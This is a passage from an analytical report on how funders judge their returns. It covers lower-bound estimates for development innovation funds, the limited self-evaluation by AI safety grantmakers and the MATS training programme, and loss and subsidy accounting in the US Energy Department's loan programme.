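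Sornette and Zajdenweber also criticise a 1993 American law that makes government agencies measure their research against goals set in advance. They think this suits ordinary results but misses the unpredictable discoveries that matter most. The criticism applies to any funder that writes down its standard for success beforehand. A partial answer is for the funder to decide in advance who will judge whether an unexpected result counts as a success, when they will judge it and how large the effect must be.

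Studies of whole economies avoid the problem of small samples by adding up very many projects. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* reviews several. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers compared actual income growth with a hypothetical world in which innovation stops and incomes stay flat, then divided the gains by total spending on research and development. They estimated about $13.30 of benefit per dollar, and more than $20 when they included health improvements and benefits to other countries. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated a gross return of 140% to 210% on public research outside defence.

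Given these results, research probably pays for itself overall, although Jones and Summers's figure depends on assuming that incomes wouldn't have grown at all without it. The results don't show whether a particular funder chose well, since a high average can include many funders that achieved very little. The Innovation Growth Lab also found no agreed way to measure benefits that don't appear in economic statistics, which would include most of the benefits of AI safety research.

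### How the lower-bound method works

Kremer, Sasha Gallant, Olga Rostapshova and Milan Thomas found a way to evaluate a portfolio when a few projects produce most of its value. The evaluator measures those few carefully, counts all the others as worth nothing, and compares the result with the cost of the entire portfolio. This gives a lower bound on the portfolio's return, because any good the other projects did would raise it.

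They began with all 43 awards that DIV made between 2010 and 2012, which went to 41 innovations and totaled $19.3 million. The portfolio cost $16 million in 2010 dollars, including administration. This is less than the face value of the awards, presumably because they adjusted for inflation and discounted later payments.

Next they looked for innovations that had reached more than a million people and found nine. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, only five had good enough data on their effects. These were the water dispensers, a scheme to sell cheap reading glasses, stickers to make minibuses safer, a digital system for monitoring attendance, and software for community health workers. They kept the other 36 innovations in the calculation as pure cost.

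For each of the five, the authors multiplied the number of people reached by the net benefit per person. They then credited DIV with a share of the result equal to its share of the money spent on developing the innovation. Two of the cases show how this works:

- DIV put $430,000 into glasses for people whose near vision has weakened with age. A trial found that they raised tea pickers' productivity by 22%, and the authors assumed a gain of half that. The programme distributed 6.8 million pairs in 43 countries. DIV had supplied 5% of the development money, so its share of the net benefits was $31.8 million.
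- DIV put $207,000 into stickers that encourage passengers in Kenyan minibuses to speak up about dangerous driving. Accidents fell by 25%, and the stickers spread to more than 40,000 minibuses. DIV's share was 28%, or $2.6 million.

Together, the five innovations produced $281 million in discounted net benefits by the end of 2019, about 17 times the portfolio's cost of $16 million. The glasses alone would have covered that cost about twice, so the finding that DIV paid off doesn't depend on every estimate being right. But the glasses and the stickers account for only 12% of the benefits, so the ratio of 17 depends mostly on the other three innovations.

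### From 5 to 17 to 39

An earlier version of the analysis gave a much lower figure. In his Nobel lecture, Kremer reported that by the end of 2018, four innovations had produced benefits more than five times the cost of the portfolio. By May 2021, the abstract of an NYU Abu Dhabi talk, *Is Development Economics a Good Investment* (2021), put the return at $17 or more per dollar.

The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, attributes the rise to updated estimates of the innovations' effects and to a wider range of benefits. The later analysis also covered a fifth innovation and another year of results. Both analyses covered the same set of old grants, so the increase didn't come from DIV choosing better projects. The two figures are compatible because both are lower bounds, and a portfolio that returned at least 17 also returned at least 5. But a threefold change within two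 years shows how much the estimate depends on which benefits the analysts count and how they value them.

Publicity for DIV has sometimes overstated how much of its spending the result covers. USAID (2022) listed the 17:1 return alongside the $172 million DIV had invested by then, and mentioned only in a footnote that the return came from the early portfolio, which was about a tenth of that amount.

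DIV closed when the government dismantled USAID. In February 2026 it reopened as the DIV Fund, a private nonprofit. The Center for Global Development counts 327 investments in 53 countries over DIV's 14 years inside USAID and still cites the 17:1 return. DIV Fund's *Testing bright ideas* now claims $39 in social returns for every dollar spent. It calls this an updated estimate but refers readers to an analysis of an earlier subset of the grants. The fund needs donors, so 17:1 is the safer figure until outsiders have examined the higher one.

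### The Global Innovation Fund's version

The Global Innovation Fund, which also backs early-stage projects that benefit poor people in developing countries, applied the method to 38 innovations it supported between 2015 and 2018. It valued five of the fastest growing. By the end of 2022, these had produced $1.68 billion in benefits after operating costs, of which the fund credited itself with $582 million. Its costs for all 38, including its own administration, were $99 million before discounting. At a 7% discount rate, the ratio was 5.

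| Innovation | Total net benefits | Credited to the fund | Share credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Acre Fund (services for small farmers) | $710m | $71m | 10% |
| Development Media International (family planning messages on radio) | $526m | $343m | 65% |
| Educational Initiatives (learning software) | $188m | $47m | 25% |
| Paga (mobile payments) | $157m | $61m | 39% |
| Lively Minds (early childhood education) | $99m | $61m | 62% |

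The last column has a large effect on the total. Development Media International provides 59% of the credited benefits, largely because the fund claims credit for 65% of what that organization achieved. If the fund had claimed only 10%, as it did for One Acre Fund, its credited total would have been about $292 million and the ratio roughly 2.5.

The Global Innovation Fund writes that there is "no unique, correct way to allocate credit", and it used two rules. Where it could separate the cost of developing an innovation from the cost of running it, it claimed credit in proportion to its share of the development cost, as Kremer and his colleagues did. Where it could not, but the project would plausibly have failed without that round of funding, it claimed credit in proportion to its share of the round. The second rule can give a funder a large share of the credit for everything a project achieves,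 and it depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the funding.

The fund also writes that its ratio can only rise over time, because the costs are already counted and more benefits will follow. That is true only if its estimates of past benefits are not later revised down. If a later trial found a smaller effect from the radio messages, the ratio would fall.

### How much can the bound bear?

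Counting the unmeasured projects as zero is cautious only if they did no net harm. For DIV, that assumption seems reasonable. The 36 uncounted innovations would have had to do $265 million of damage to cancel the portfolio's gain, and most were things like solar lamps, hand-washing devices and savings schemes. Some could have backfired, but it's hard to see how a $100,000 pilot of a water filter could do damage on that scale.

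The benefits might have come without DIV. Crediting DIV with benefits in proportion to its share of the development money prevents two funders from claiming the same benefit, but Kremer notes on his slides that the procedure "does not get at counterfactual". DIV's 5% share of the benefits from the glasses was worth $31.8 million, so the total was $636 million. DIV caused none of that if other donors would have supplied its $430,000 at the same time, and all of it if the glasses would never have spread without DIV. The 5% is an accounting convention between those extremes, so the 17-to-1 return isn't strictly a lower bound on what DIV caused.

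Duflo and Kremer argue that funds like DIV pay for projects that the private sector wouldn't fund because the profits are too small. That seems plausible for stickers and water dispensers, but another charity or government might still have stepped in. The best defence is that DIV would have broken even even if 94% of its credited benefits would have come without it. But breaking even is a low standard for aid money, since a donor could have put the same $16 million into another programme that returns several dollars per dollar.

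An evaluator can fairly count only the best projects' benefits in the numerator, because the denominator includes the cost of all the projects. The evaluator could still make a fund look better than it is by choosing a favorable group of grants or cut-off. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Kremer and his colleagues calling their threshold of a million people "an arbitrary cut-off motivated by the costliness of detailed data collection". The threshold is probably not a serious problem, because leaving out an innovation can only lower the total unless that innovation did harm.

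Exaggerated effects are a bigger worry. Projects often attract money to expand because an early trial went unusually well, and some of that success is luck that won't recur in 43 countries. Halving the estimated effect of the glasses was a sensible precaution. The Global Innovation Fund relied partly on One Acre Fund's own monitoring of farmers' profits, so outsiders have less reason to be confident in its estimate. Kremer discloses that he also has an interest in the result. He co-founded DIV, was its scientific director, and helped invent the water dispensers.

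Published evaluations may also overrepresent funds that did unusually well. If ten funds with heavy-tailed returns each made 40 grants, about one would do better than its true mean, and that fund would have the strongest reason to publish. DIV's figure of 17 is good evidence that its early grants did well, but much weaker evidence about the returns on its later grants or those of another fund with the same rules.

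### When the benefit is a catastrophe that did not happen

The method works for glasses because a trial can compare tea pickers with and without them, but nobody can observe how the world would have gone without a particular safety grant.

Suppose a funder values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $10 trillion, and one of its grants cuts the chance of that catastrophe from 10% to 9.9999%. The grant lowers the chance by one in a million, so its expected value is $10 million. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe is 90.0001% with the grant and 90% without it. These chances are so close that whether the catastrophe happens is practically no evidence of whether the grant worked.

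An evaluator who valued only measurable successes would therefore often have no benefits to count. The lower bound on the return would be zero, which is correct but uninformative. The evaluator could use the funder's own estimates of how much each grant reduced the risk, but then the successes would be whichever grants the funder already believed in. These estimates are also much less certain than DIV's. DIV's portfolio would still break even if its benefits had been overestimated by a factor of 17, whereas two reasonable people can differ by a factor of a thousand over how much a paper on neural networks reduced the chance of catastrophe.

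The other assumptions are weaker here too. As the dispute over the OpenAI grant suggests, one harmful grant could outweigh all the others, so counting the unmeasured grants as zero isn't conservative. It is also uncertain how much of the work would have happened anyway, since AI companies have commercial reasons to solve some safety problems themselves. If a grant only brings a result forward by a few months, its value depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive, which can't be determined by a trial.

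Parts of the method would still be useful. An AI safety funder could choose a group of grants before the results are in, include every failure and all its overheads in the cost, and publish the share of the credit it claims for each success. It could also work out what the portfolio would need to have achieved to be worth its cost. If a catastrophe is valued at £10 trillion, the £27 million the Alignment Project has raised would need to cut the risk by about 2.7 in a million. Nobody could observe a change that small, but critics could at least ask which of the 60 projects might have produced it and how.

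Some safety work also has ordinary benefits that an evaluator can measure, such as fixing software flaws that criminals would otherwise exploit. A funder could value these benefits the way Kremer and his colleagues valued the glasses. If they were worth 30% of the portfolio's cost, the benefits that nobody can measure would have to justify only the other 70%.

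## What AI safety funders know about their own results

No large AI safety funder appears to have published a return on its whole portfolio, or even a lower bound like the one Kremer and his colleagues calculated for DIV. Funders publish a good deal about how much they give and to whom, but their reporting on results consists of selected successes, a few admissions of disappointment and headcounts from the training programmes they support.

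### Coefficient Giving's annual reviews

In his annual public review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), reported about $50 million in funding for technical AI safety research in 2024 and called that pace too slow. He attributed the slow pace to Coefficient's difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and its disappointment with the returns on earlier technical grants. He added that Coefficient had been slow to notice how progress in AI was changing what such research could achieve.

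This is probably the most important thing Coefficient has published about its results in AI safety, but it is hard to interpret because Berger did not say which grants had disappointed, what his staff had expected of them or how they measured the returns. The early grants may have been bad bets, good bets that failed, or work whose value had not shown yet. Coefficient held back on technical research partly because earlier grants had gone badly, and it later decided that this was a mistake. Early researchers had no AI systems capable enough to show the behaviour they worried about, so their results were a poor guide to what the same money could buy once such systems existed.

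Coefficient then increased its technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, with more than 200 grants, by Berger's later count. He argued that better AI models had made experiments more useful, and that the field now lacked money and people more than promising lines of research. He was forecasting returns, and had conceded a year earlier that the results of the expansion remained to be seen.

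In the same letter, Berger admitted that he had struggled for years to describe Coefficient's track record crisply. He listed its biggest wins, with numbers for most causes: over 100,000 lives saved through global health grants, more than 3 billion farm animals living in better conditions, and hundreds of thousands of new homes made possible. For AI, he wrote that Coefficient had jump-started the field and supported people who went on to do important work. His main example is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, which got its first $250,000 in 2019 when it was some students' side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. MATS is a success, but Berger picked it because it grew, and he did not say how many similar grants from those years failed.

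Outsiders have little data for checking the record themselves. In late 2024, someone searched Coefficient's public grants database and found $28 million in technical safety grants for that year, about two thirds of it for tests of AI capabilities. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the website did not yet list every approved grant, and Berger later put the total at about $50 million. Berger has since warned that the database gives an "increasingly inaccurate picture" because it mostly leaves out money from newer donors, and that Coefficient may retire it.

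In its 2026 update, Coefficient Giving calls its spending totals a proxy for finding many opportunities that excite its staff, but staff form that view before they see results. Renewals are better evidence, since the people who approve them have seen some of the work. Coefficient has renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four. It has also recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Still, Coefficient also made the original grants, and its budget was growing so fast that it might have doubled its support for a merely adequate grantee.

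### The smaller funders

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, many of them to individual researchers outside universities. It has come closer than most funders to promising a proper retrospective. One of its managers agreed with critics that it should publish more evaluations of past grants, and said it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results. The manager did not explain why. The fund planned separate evaluations of technical research, governance, biosecurity, communications and the building of research fields. It wanted outside evaluators to reduce bias, though probably from within effective altruism, the movement the fund belongs to.

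Some of the fund's grants pay people to learn skills for a safety career. Light internal checks suggested that these grants were often useful, and the fund hoped to have data to share within months, but no evaluation of them appears to be public. The most concrete result the fund has shared is that, judging by progress reports, its few "speculative advocacy" grants had rarely succeeded.

The fund has also argued for its own importance in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, which points to its support for early-stage researchers outside academia, whom few other funders reach. The piece leaves cost-effectiveness to a different kind of analysis. If nobody else would pay for these projects, the fund's money makes them happen. But other funders may have declined some of them for good reasons, so the argument needs evidence about how the projects turned out.

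Manifund publishes more detail about individual decisions than any of the other funders. For its 2025 cycle it lists 146 grants totalling $2.0 million, many with the regrantor's reasons. It doesn't list outcomes, but the payments and comments give some clues about them. Joel Becker gave $72,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, in four payments between July and December 2025, so he was presumably happy with its work after the first. When he gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, he wrote that his earlier opinion of its founder had held up well. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher who gave Forethought $100,000, said its work had opened up new areas of research for him. His testimony is useful because he uses the work, though he had already decided to fund more of it.

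Manifund's data could still become valuable because the regrantors wrote down their reasons before they knew the results. In two years, anyone could check which reasons proved correct.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not appear to have published any review of its past grants. Neither does the Alignment Project, but most of its projects are too new to have produced anything worth reviewing.

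### What funders count instead

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented, so funders look for changes that ought to come earlier. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* sorts Coefficient's AI grants by three aims: making dangerous capabilities visible, developing safeguards, and building up the people and institutions that can respond. Funders can count progress towards each aim, but each count covers only some of the steps between a grant and a safer world.

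A funder that rewards citations can learn to prefer the worse grant, as a made-up example shows. One grant has an 80% chance of producing a widely cited paper and, if it does, a 2% chance that an AI developer adopts the method. Another has a 30% chance of producing a widely cited paper and, if it does, a 20% chance of adoption. The first grant is much more likely to look like a success, but its chance of getting a method adopted is only 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6%, compared with 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% for the second.

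*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an advertisement for the programme, lists more than 150 papers by its fellows, more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37 (37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each). These numbers matter only if other researchers learn something from the papers, turn it into a better safety method and persuade a developer to use it. A citation shows only that another author mentioned the paper, perhaps to disagree with it. The fellows also work with established mentors, some at the leading AI companies, who might have published much the same research with somebody else.

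Berger and Oehlsen describe two studies of AI and biological weapons, both by groups Coefficient had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. The studies examined somewhat different conditions, and both may have been worth funding, but their citation counts would not help a government decide which one to act on.

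**Methods that AI companies adopt.** Adoption is closer to the goal. In 2024, Coefficient spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do, and Berger reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British governments were already using some of them to check whether AI can help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. Such a test reduces risk if it reveals a danger that the company would otherwise have missed and the company then changes its plans. But a company can also run the test, publish the score and release the model anyway. New models also often make a test obsolete soon after it appears.

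A funder would learn more by asking which decision the test changed. It also needs to know who funded the test. Berger and Oehlsen's examples of valuable safeguards include company safety policies that require stronger precautions when specific warning signs appear, but they add that Coefficient funded only some of the work on their list.

A grantee's proposal for a law passes through legislators, regulators and company lawyers before it affects an AI system. Several groups usually work on the same bill, and each can claim it as a success. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and make developers assess risks before releasing a model, but the governor vetoed it. Counting laws enacted would give the campaign a score of zero. Berger suspected that its true value could be negative, because the bill's original version seems to have provoked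 some influential people into opposing AI safety regulation. The value could also be positive, if the failed bill made it easier to write SB 53, a later Californian proposal that Berger and Oehlsen list as valuable.

A training programme helps if it brings someone into AI safety who would otherwise have done something else, and who then does useful work. A headcount includes people who would have joined anyway, and gives the same weight to a brilliant researcher as to a mediocre one, which matters a lot if a few researchers produce most of the value. But people are much easier to track than risks, and MATS has tracked its alumni for several years.

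### What the MATS surveys can support

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an early survey from 2024, covered the first four MATS programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Replies came from 72 alumni, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, where control means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, bringing the total to 78%. Only one respondent was working on making AI more capable.

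The true share of people working in the field could be anywhere from 36% (0.78 × 46%), if none of the 54% who didn't respond worked in it, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left a field are probably less keen to answer a survey about it, so the true share was more likely below 78% than above it.

The survey's results also depend heavily on definitions. MATS corrected its list of alumni working on AI capabilities, which had included two people outside the survey's scope. Of the three who remained, two had joined Anthropic to work on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, and one of these described the job as both alignment and pretraining. Reasonable people would disagree about whether such a person counts as a gain for safety.

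The newest survey is from the third quarter of 2025, when MATS asked its alumni where they worked, what they had published, whether they had received funding since the programme and what they credited MATS with. It got 123 replies, most of them from recent cohorts. That is about 28% of the 446 fellows MATS had trained by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, and a slightly larger share of those who had started by the time of the survey. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, and that their views on what MATS did for them are subjective.

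In its publicity, MATS relies on a simpler figure, that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. It specifies elsewhere that this refers to people who graduated before 2025. Berger repeated the figure in his 2026 letter, where he also disclosed that his wife had recently joined MATS as a research manager. The figure may well be accurate, but a funder also needs to know how many of these alumni would be working in the field without the programme.

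As far as anyone can tell from its surveys, MATS has not published the comparison group needed for a sound estimate of its cost per additional researcher, but some arithmetic shows the range. Each fellow in summer 2026 receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. That comes to $27,000 per fellow, or $2.7 million for 100 fellows, before housing, travel, offices and staff. The table assumes that 80 of the 100 end up in the field.

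| Fellows who would have entered the field anyway | Additional researchers | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 80 | $33,750 |
| 40 of 100 | 40 | $67,500 |
| 60 of 100 | 20 | $135,000 |
| 75 of 100 | 5 | $540,000 |

The 80% figure fits all four rows. One of the lower rows is plausible because MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people who are admitted at that rate are often already committed to the subject and have other options.

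A better evaluation would follow the applicants whom MATS nearly accepted. A cohort has about 120 fellows, and the acceptance rate implies between 1,700 and 3,000 applicants, so there should be plenty of near misses to follow. Until recently each mentor's stream chose its own fellows, but in 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, which should make it easier to compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected.

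Suppose MATS compared 60 applicants on each side of the acceptance line and found that 80% of the accepted applicants and 60% of the rejected ones worked in AI safety two years later. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. At $27,000 per fellow, each additional researcher would have cost between $75,000 and $675,000. With 240 applicants on each side, the margin would shrink to about 8 points, and the cost would be between $96,000 and $225,000. MATS would need to pool several cohorts to get this narrower range, which it could start doing now.

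Some rejected applicants will join other training programmes, so comparing MATS participants with them makes MATS look less effective than it would against no training at all. That comparison still works for a donor deciding whether to support MATS, since the other programmes will exist either way. It would mislead a donor like Coefficient Giving, which supports several of the programmes and could shrink or expand them all together.

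### The complaint about informal judgement

How grantmakers choose matters a lot when results are hard to measure. In 2025, the director of a small Washington advocacy group that closed for lack of money published its rejection letters from several AI safety funders. Coefficient praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and how much difference it made. Coefficient's letter contained no scores or benchmarks, and most of the other letters had even less detail. The director concluded that the big funders rely on intuition and that nobody, including the funders, can tell whether their decisions match their stated values.

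He had helped American counties award money for homelessness services, and he contrasted that process with AI governance funding. In the counties, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers could not count, and the final ranking was public. He thought funders should be able to overrule such a scoresheet if they wrote down why. He thought half a percent of the money going to AI governance would pay for a couple of full-time staff to design one.

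His group had lost its funding, so he was not a neutral judge, and the funders may have been right about the group. But the letters show that a rejected applicant could not learn what standard it had missed. Other applicants have made similar complaints.

Funders and their staff have given several answers, some better than others.

Some funders already publish their criteria. Coefficient's criteria for governance grants include track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, and it says that it weighs them holistically. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* also lists a track record, along with a clear theory of how a project would reduce risk. Such lists help people write better applications, but they don't settle what happens when an applicant is strong on one criterion and weak on another, as in most hard cases.

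A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund went further and doubted that any functional fund has formal criteria, but the homelessness programmes had them, and the AI Security Institute judged first-stage applications to the Alignment Project on five. The manager made a better argument that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles because a single scoresheet could lead them all to repeat the same mistake.

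Another grantmaker worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are rewarded for it. If a funder gives points for meetings with congressional offices, advocates will arrange many pointless meetings. The critic replied that the funder can also score the quality of the meetings. Scoring quality works better for shelters, where a clean bed is very close to what the funder wants, than for AI safety, where even a perfect meeting is several uncertain steps away from reducing risk.

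Some people in the field once hoped to get around this by estimating the final effect directly. One grantmaker suggested counting "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The earlier break-even figure for the Alignment Project is about 2.7 micro-dooms. The grantmaker later decided that correct estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly have to make qualitative best guesses. The critic thought even a rough number would be better than none. He may be right when two grants differ by a factor of a thousand, but most decisions near the funding line probably involve much smaller differences.

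The most practical defence is that evaluating old grants takes time that already scarce grantmakers could spend on new ones. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund work part-time, usually on top of demanding jobs, and the fund has found it hard to recruit more because good researchers would rather do research. Coefficient has trouble recruiting too, and extended a deadline because too few people had applied, according to the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

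The time needed for careful reviews is a good reason not to evaluate every grant. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 226 grants and 70 staff for Coefficient's AI safety work. If each review took one person two weeks, reviewing every grant would take 452 weeks, or nearly ten years of that person's work. A random sample of 20 would take 40 weeks, a small commitment for a funder of Coefficient's size, and would be far more informative than a list of favourite successes. The sample would probably miss the rare grants that produce most of the value, so the funder should also review its largest grants.

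Scoring grants beforehand would also let funders test the expert judgement they rely on. The Long-Term Future Fund is well placed to do this because its managers already score each application from −5 to +5. The fund used to approve applications with an average score above a threshold between 2.0 and 2.5, and it later raised the threshold to 2.9, so it has funded some projects it would now reject. If those projects did about as well as the ones with higher scores, scores near the threshold carry little information, and the managers could spend less time arguing over them.

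## How loans and compute subsidies are judged

The figures that lenders publish can make a loan programme look profitable when it costs money, even though loans should be easier to judge than grants because the lender's accounts show whether the borrower repaid. One example is the US Energy Department's loan programme, which Congress created in 2005 to finance energy projects that private lenders considered too risky. The office that runs it, long known as the Loan Programs Office, is now the Office of Energy Dominance Financing.

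### Solyndra and Tesla

Arguments about the programme usually start with two companies it backed in 2009. Solyndra, which made solar panels, received $528 million and went bankrupt in September 2011 (Furchtgott-Roth, 2012, *Solyndra and the Perils of Green Industrial Policy*). The government lost almost all of it. Tesla, then a small carmaker, borrowed $465 million. It repaid the whole loan in May 2013, nine years early, with about $20 million in interest, according to Primack (2013), *Obama’s energy loan program is no boondoggle after all*.

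Rodrik pairs Tesla and Solyndra to show why a portfolio shouldn't be judged by one failure, but Tesla's interest covered less than 4% of the loss on Solyndra. The department would have needed about 26 borrowers like Tesla to cover that loss, even before counting what the government paid to borrow the money it lent.

### What a 2% loss rate leaves out

The table compares the Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary* with newer figures from *DOE EDF*, the department's presentation for possible borrowers. Both cover the programme's whole life and include loan guarantees, which are promises to repay a lender if the borrower doesn't.

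| | 30 September 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees issued | $94.0bn | $126.3bn |
| Money paid out | $49.0bn | $52.8bn |
| Principal repaid | $17.3bn | $17.8bn |
| Interest paid | $6.2bn | $6.9bn |
| Actual and estimated losses | $1.03bn | $1.03bn |
| Losses as a share of money paid out | 2.1% | 2.0% |

The loss rate fell between the two dates even though losses did not, because the department had paid out another $3.8 billion and new borrowers rarely default within months. Solyndra accounts for about half of all the losses, so the rate also depends heavily on one decision from 2009.

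Borrowers still owed about $34 billion in June 2026. Losses were 5.5% of the money that had been either repaid or lost. This probably overstates the final rate, since weak companies tend to fail early while sound ones repay over decades, but it shows how much is still undecided. The programme has also grown a great deal. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs*, a 2025 report by Congress's auditors, counted $43.9 billion in loans and guarantees up to September 2024, most of them approved before 2016. Roughly two thirds of the lending has therefore come since then, and the 2% is very weak evidence about it.

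Supporters often compare the programme with commercial banks. In *Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE's Loan Programs*, O'Dell Dean and Urecki compare its 2% loss rate with 1.3% for banks and conclude that the department is too cautious. But the bank figure is a delinquency rate, the share of business loans with late payments at a given time. It can't be compared with the share of money a lender has lost over two decades, because many late borrowers eventually pay and the figure leaves out loans that banks wrote off in earlier years.

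The Energy Department's loan office may be too cautious. GAO found that the office treats a credit rating of CCC+ as an adjustable minimum. According to the office's own documents, a borrower with that rating has about a 49% chance of defaulting within ten years. If every borrower were that risky and the department recovered 60% of each defaulted loan, it would lose about a fifth of its money. Its actual losses are a tenth of that, so most borrowers are probably much safer than the minimum. Former officials quoted in Mother Jones' *Trump officials claim they gutted this $400 billion climate program. They didn't* (2026) also say the office became slow and overcautious after Solyndra.

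O'Dell Dean and Urecki want the department to set a range of acceptable losses for the whole portfolio, with different limits for different programmes. This would help, because without such a range nobody can say whether a 2% loss is good. Very low losses could mean that a lender set up to finance what banks refuse is taking too little risk.

### Would the borrower have built it anyway?

A loan program can keep its losses low by lending to companies that hardly need the help. In early 2026 the department announced a $26.5 billion loan to Southern Company, a large utility in Georgia and Alabama. The final deal financed gas power instead of a solar project included in an earlier version. Former officials told Mother Jones that the switch mattered little because the utility had always planned to build both and still would.

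If so, at least that part of the loan affected who paid the financing costs more than what anybody built. The department expects its loans to save the company over $300 million a year in interest, according to Power Magazine, and says they will lower customers' bills. Those savings have some value to customers, but they are mostly a transfer from taxpayers, so an evaluator shouldn't credit the loan with the full value of the power plants.

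The department's plans favour this kind of lending. The Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing FY 2027 Congressional Justification* forecasts about $70 billion in the 2027 financial year for the programme that upgrades, replaces or adds to energy infrastructure, and about $6 billion for the older programme, which includes new technology. EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE’s Loan Authority* (2026) calculates that the infrastructure programme still has $147 billion to lend by September 2028, after the Biden administration used $47 billion and the Trump administration $56 billion. An office that has to lend large sums quickly will naturally turn to big utilities. Its loss rate would then probably fall, even if it financed fewer projects that banks would refuse.

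The restructuring of 2025–26 is also hard to see in the loss rate. *Letter from Leadership* (Beard, 2026), the director's annual review of the office, announced that the office was restructuring, revising or eliminating $83.6 billion of the $104 billion that the Biden administration had committed. Cancelled loans accounted for $29.9 billion. The office listed the other $53.6 billion as revised, which by its own definition may mean only that the terms were amended. Former staff told Mother Jones that borrowers had withdrawn from many of the cancelled loans, some before the 2024 election.

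Recorded losses stayed at $1.03 billion between September 2025 and June 2026, probably because the department had paid out little of the funding it cancelled. A loss rate doesn't count the losses avoided by cancelling bad loans before paying them out, or the benefits given up by cancelling good ones, so it can't show whether the review improved the portfolio.

### Why interest above losses does not prove a profit

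In its June 2026 figures, the Department of Energy claims a "net impact on federal budget" of +$5.87 billion, which is $6.9 billion in loan interest minus $1.03 billion in losses. The department's *Strategic Plan 2026–2030* (2026) likewise promises "positive returns for taxpayers". But according to a footnote to the June figures, the interest total excludes the interest the Treasury pays to borrow the money being lent.

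Suppose a public lender borrows $100 million at 4% and lends it for a year at 6%. Borrowers with 5% of the money default and pay no interest, and the lender recovers 40% of what they owe.

- The other borrowers pay 6% on $95 million, which is $5.7 million.
- The lender loses 60% of the $5 million in default, or $3 million.
- It pays its own creditors 4% of $100 million, or $4 million.

By the department's method, the lender has made $2.7 million ($5.7 million − $3 million). After the funding cost, it has lost $1.3 million. The lending can still be a good use of public money, but only if the public benefits that would not have happened without it are worth more than $1.3 million plus the cost of the staff who run it.

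The result is very sensitive to the default rate:

| Share of the money in default | Interest less losses | After funding cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$5.3m | +$1.3m |
| 3% | +$4.0m | About zero |
| 5% | +$2.7m | −$1.3m |
| 10% | −$0.6m | −$4.6m |

The department's actual margin is much smaller than the two percentage points in this example. It now charges three-eighths of a percentage point more than the Treasury pays on its bonds, according to Industrial Info's *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for US Energy Projects Favored by Trump*. If the Treasury pays 4%, the borrower pays 4.375%, and the department keeps only 0.375 ÷ 4.375, or about 9%, of the interest after covering its funding cost. If all $6.9 billion in interest had been earned on those terms, the margin would have been about $590 million, less than the $1.03 billion in losses.

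This isn't an estimate of the programme's true result, because older loans had different terms and borrowers also pay fees. But funding costs are certainly large, and the claimed surplus could easily be a deficit. OpenOMB's *Title 17 Innovative Technology Direct Loan Financing Account*, a public record of approved federal spending, lists about $604 million for interest to the Treasury's lending arm from just one of the programme's accounts.

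### Estimating the cost in advance

American budget law requires a federal agency to estimate a loan's *credit subsidy cost* before lending. GAO defines this as the present value of what the government expects to pay out over the life of the loan minus the present value of what it expects to get back, excluding administrative costs.

In the example, the lender pays out $100 million today. It expects to receive $102.7 million a year later, with $100.7 million in principal and interest from the sound borrowers and $2 million recovered from the others. That is worth $98.75 million today ($102.7 million ÷ 1.04), discounted at the 4% the government pays to borrow. The credit subsidy cost is therefore $1.25 million, which is the earlier $1.3 million loss in today's money, and the subsidy rate is 1.25%.

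The Department of Energy's *Loan Programs Office FY 2026 Congressional Justification* projects $5.25 billion in loans to manufacturers of advanced vehicles at an estimated subsidy cost of $287 million, about 5.5 cents per dollar lent. When a loan closes, either Congress sets aside money to cover this expected loss or the borrower pays it as a fee. Because only the expected loss has to be covered up front, a few hundred million dollars can support several billion in lending.

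Subsidy rates also reveal differences in risk that a single loss rate hides. The Office of Management and Budget's *Credit Supplement*, a technical annex to the 2026 budget, gives these estimates for the department's programmes:

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced vehicle manufacturing | 4.12% | 5.47% |
| Section 1703 (mainly new energy technology) | 1.17% | 14.08% |
| Section 1706 (existing energy infrastructure) | −0.87% | 0.55% |

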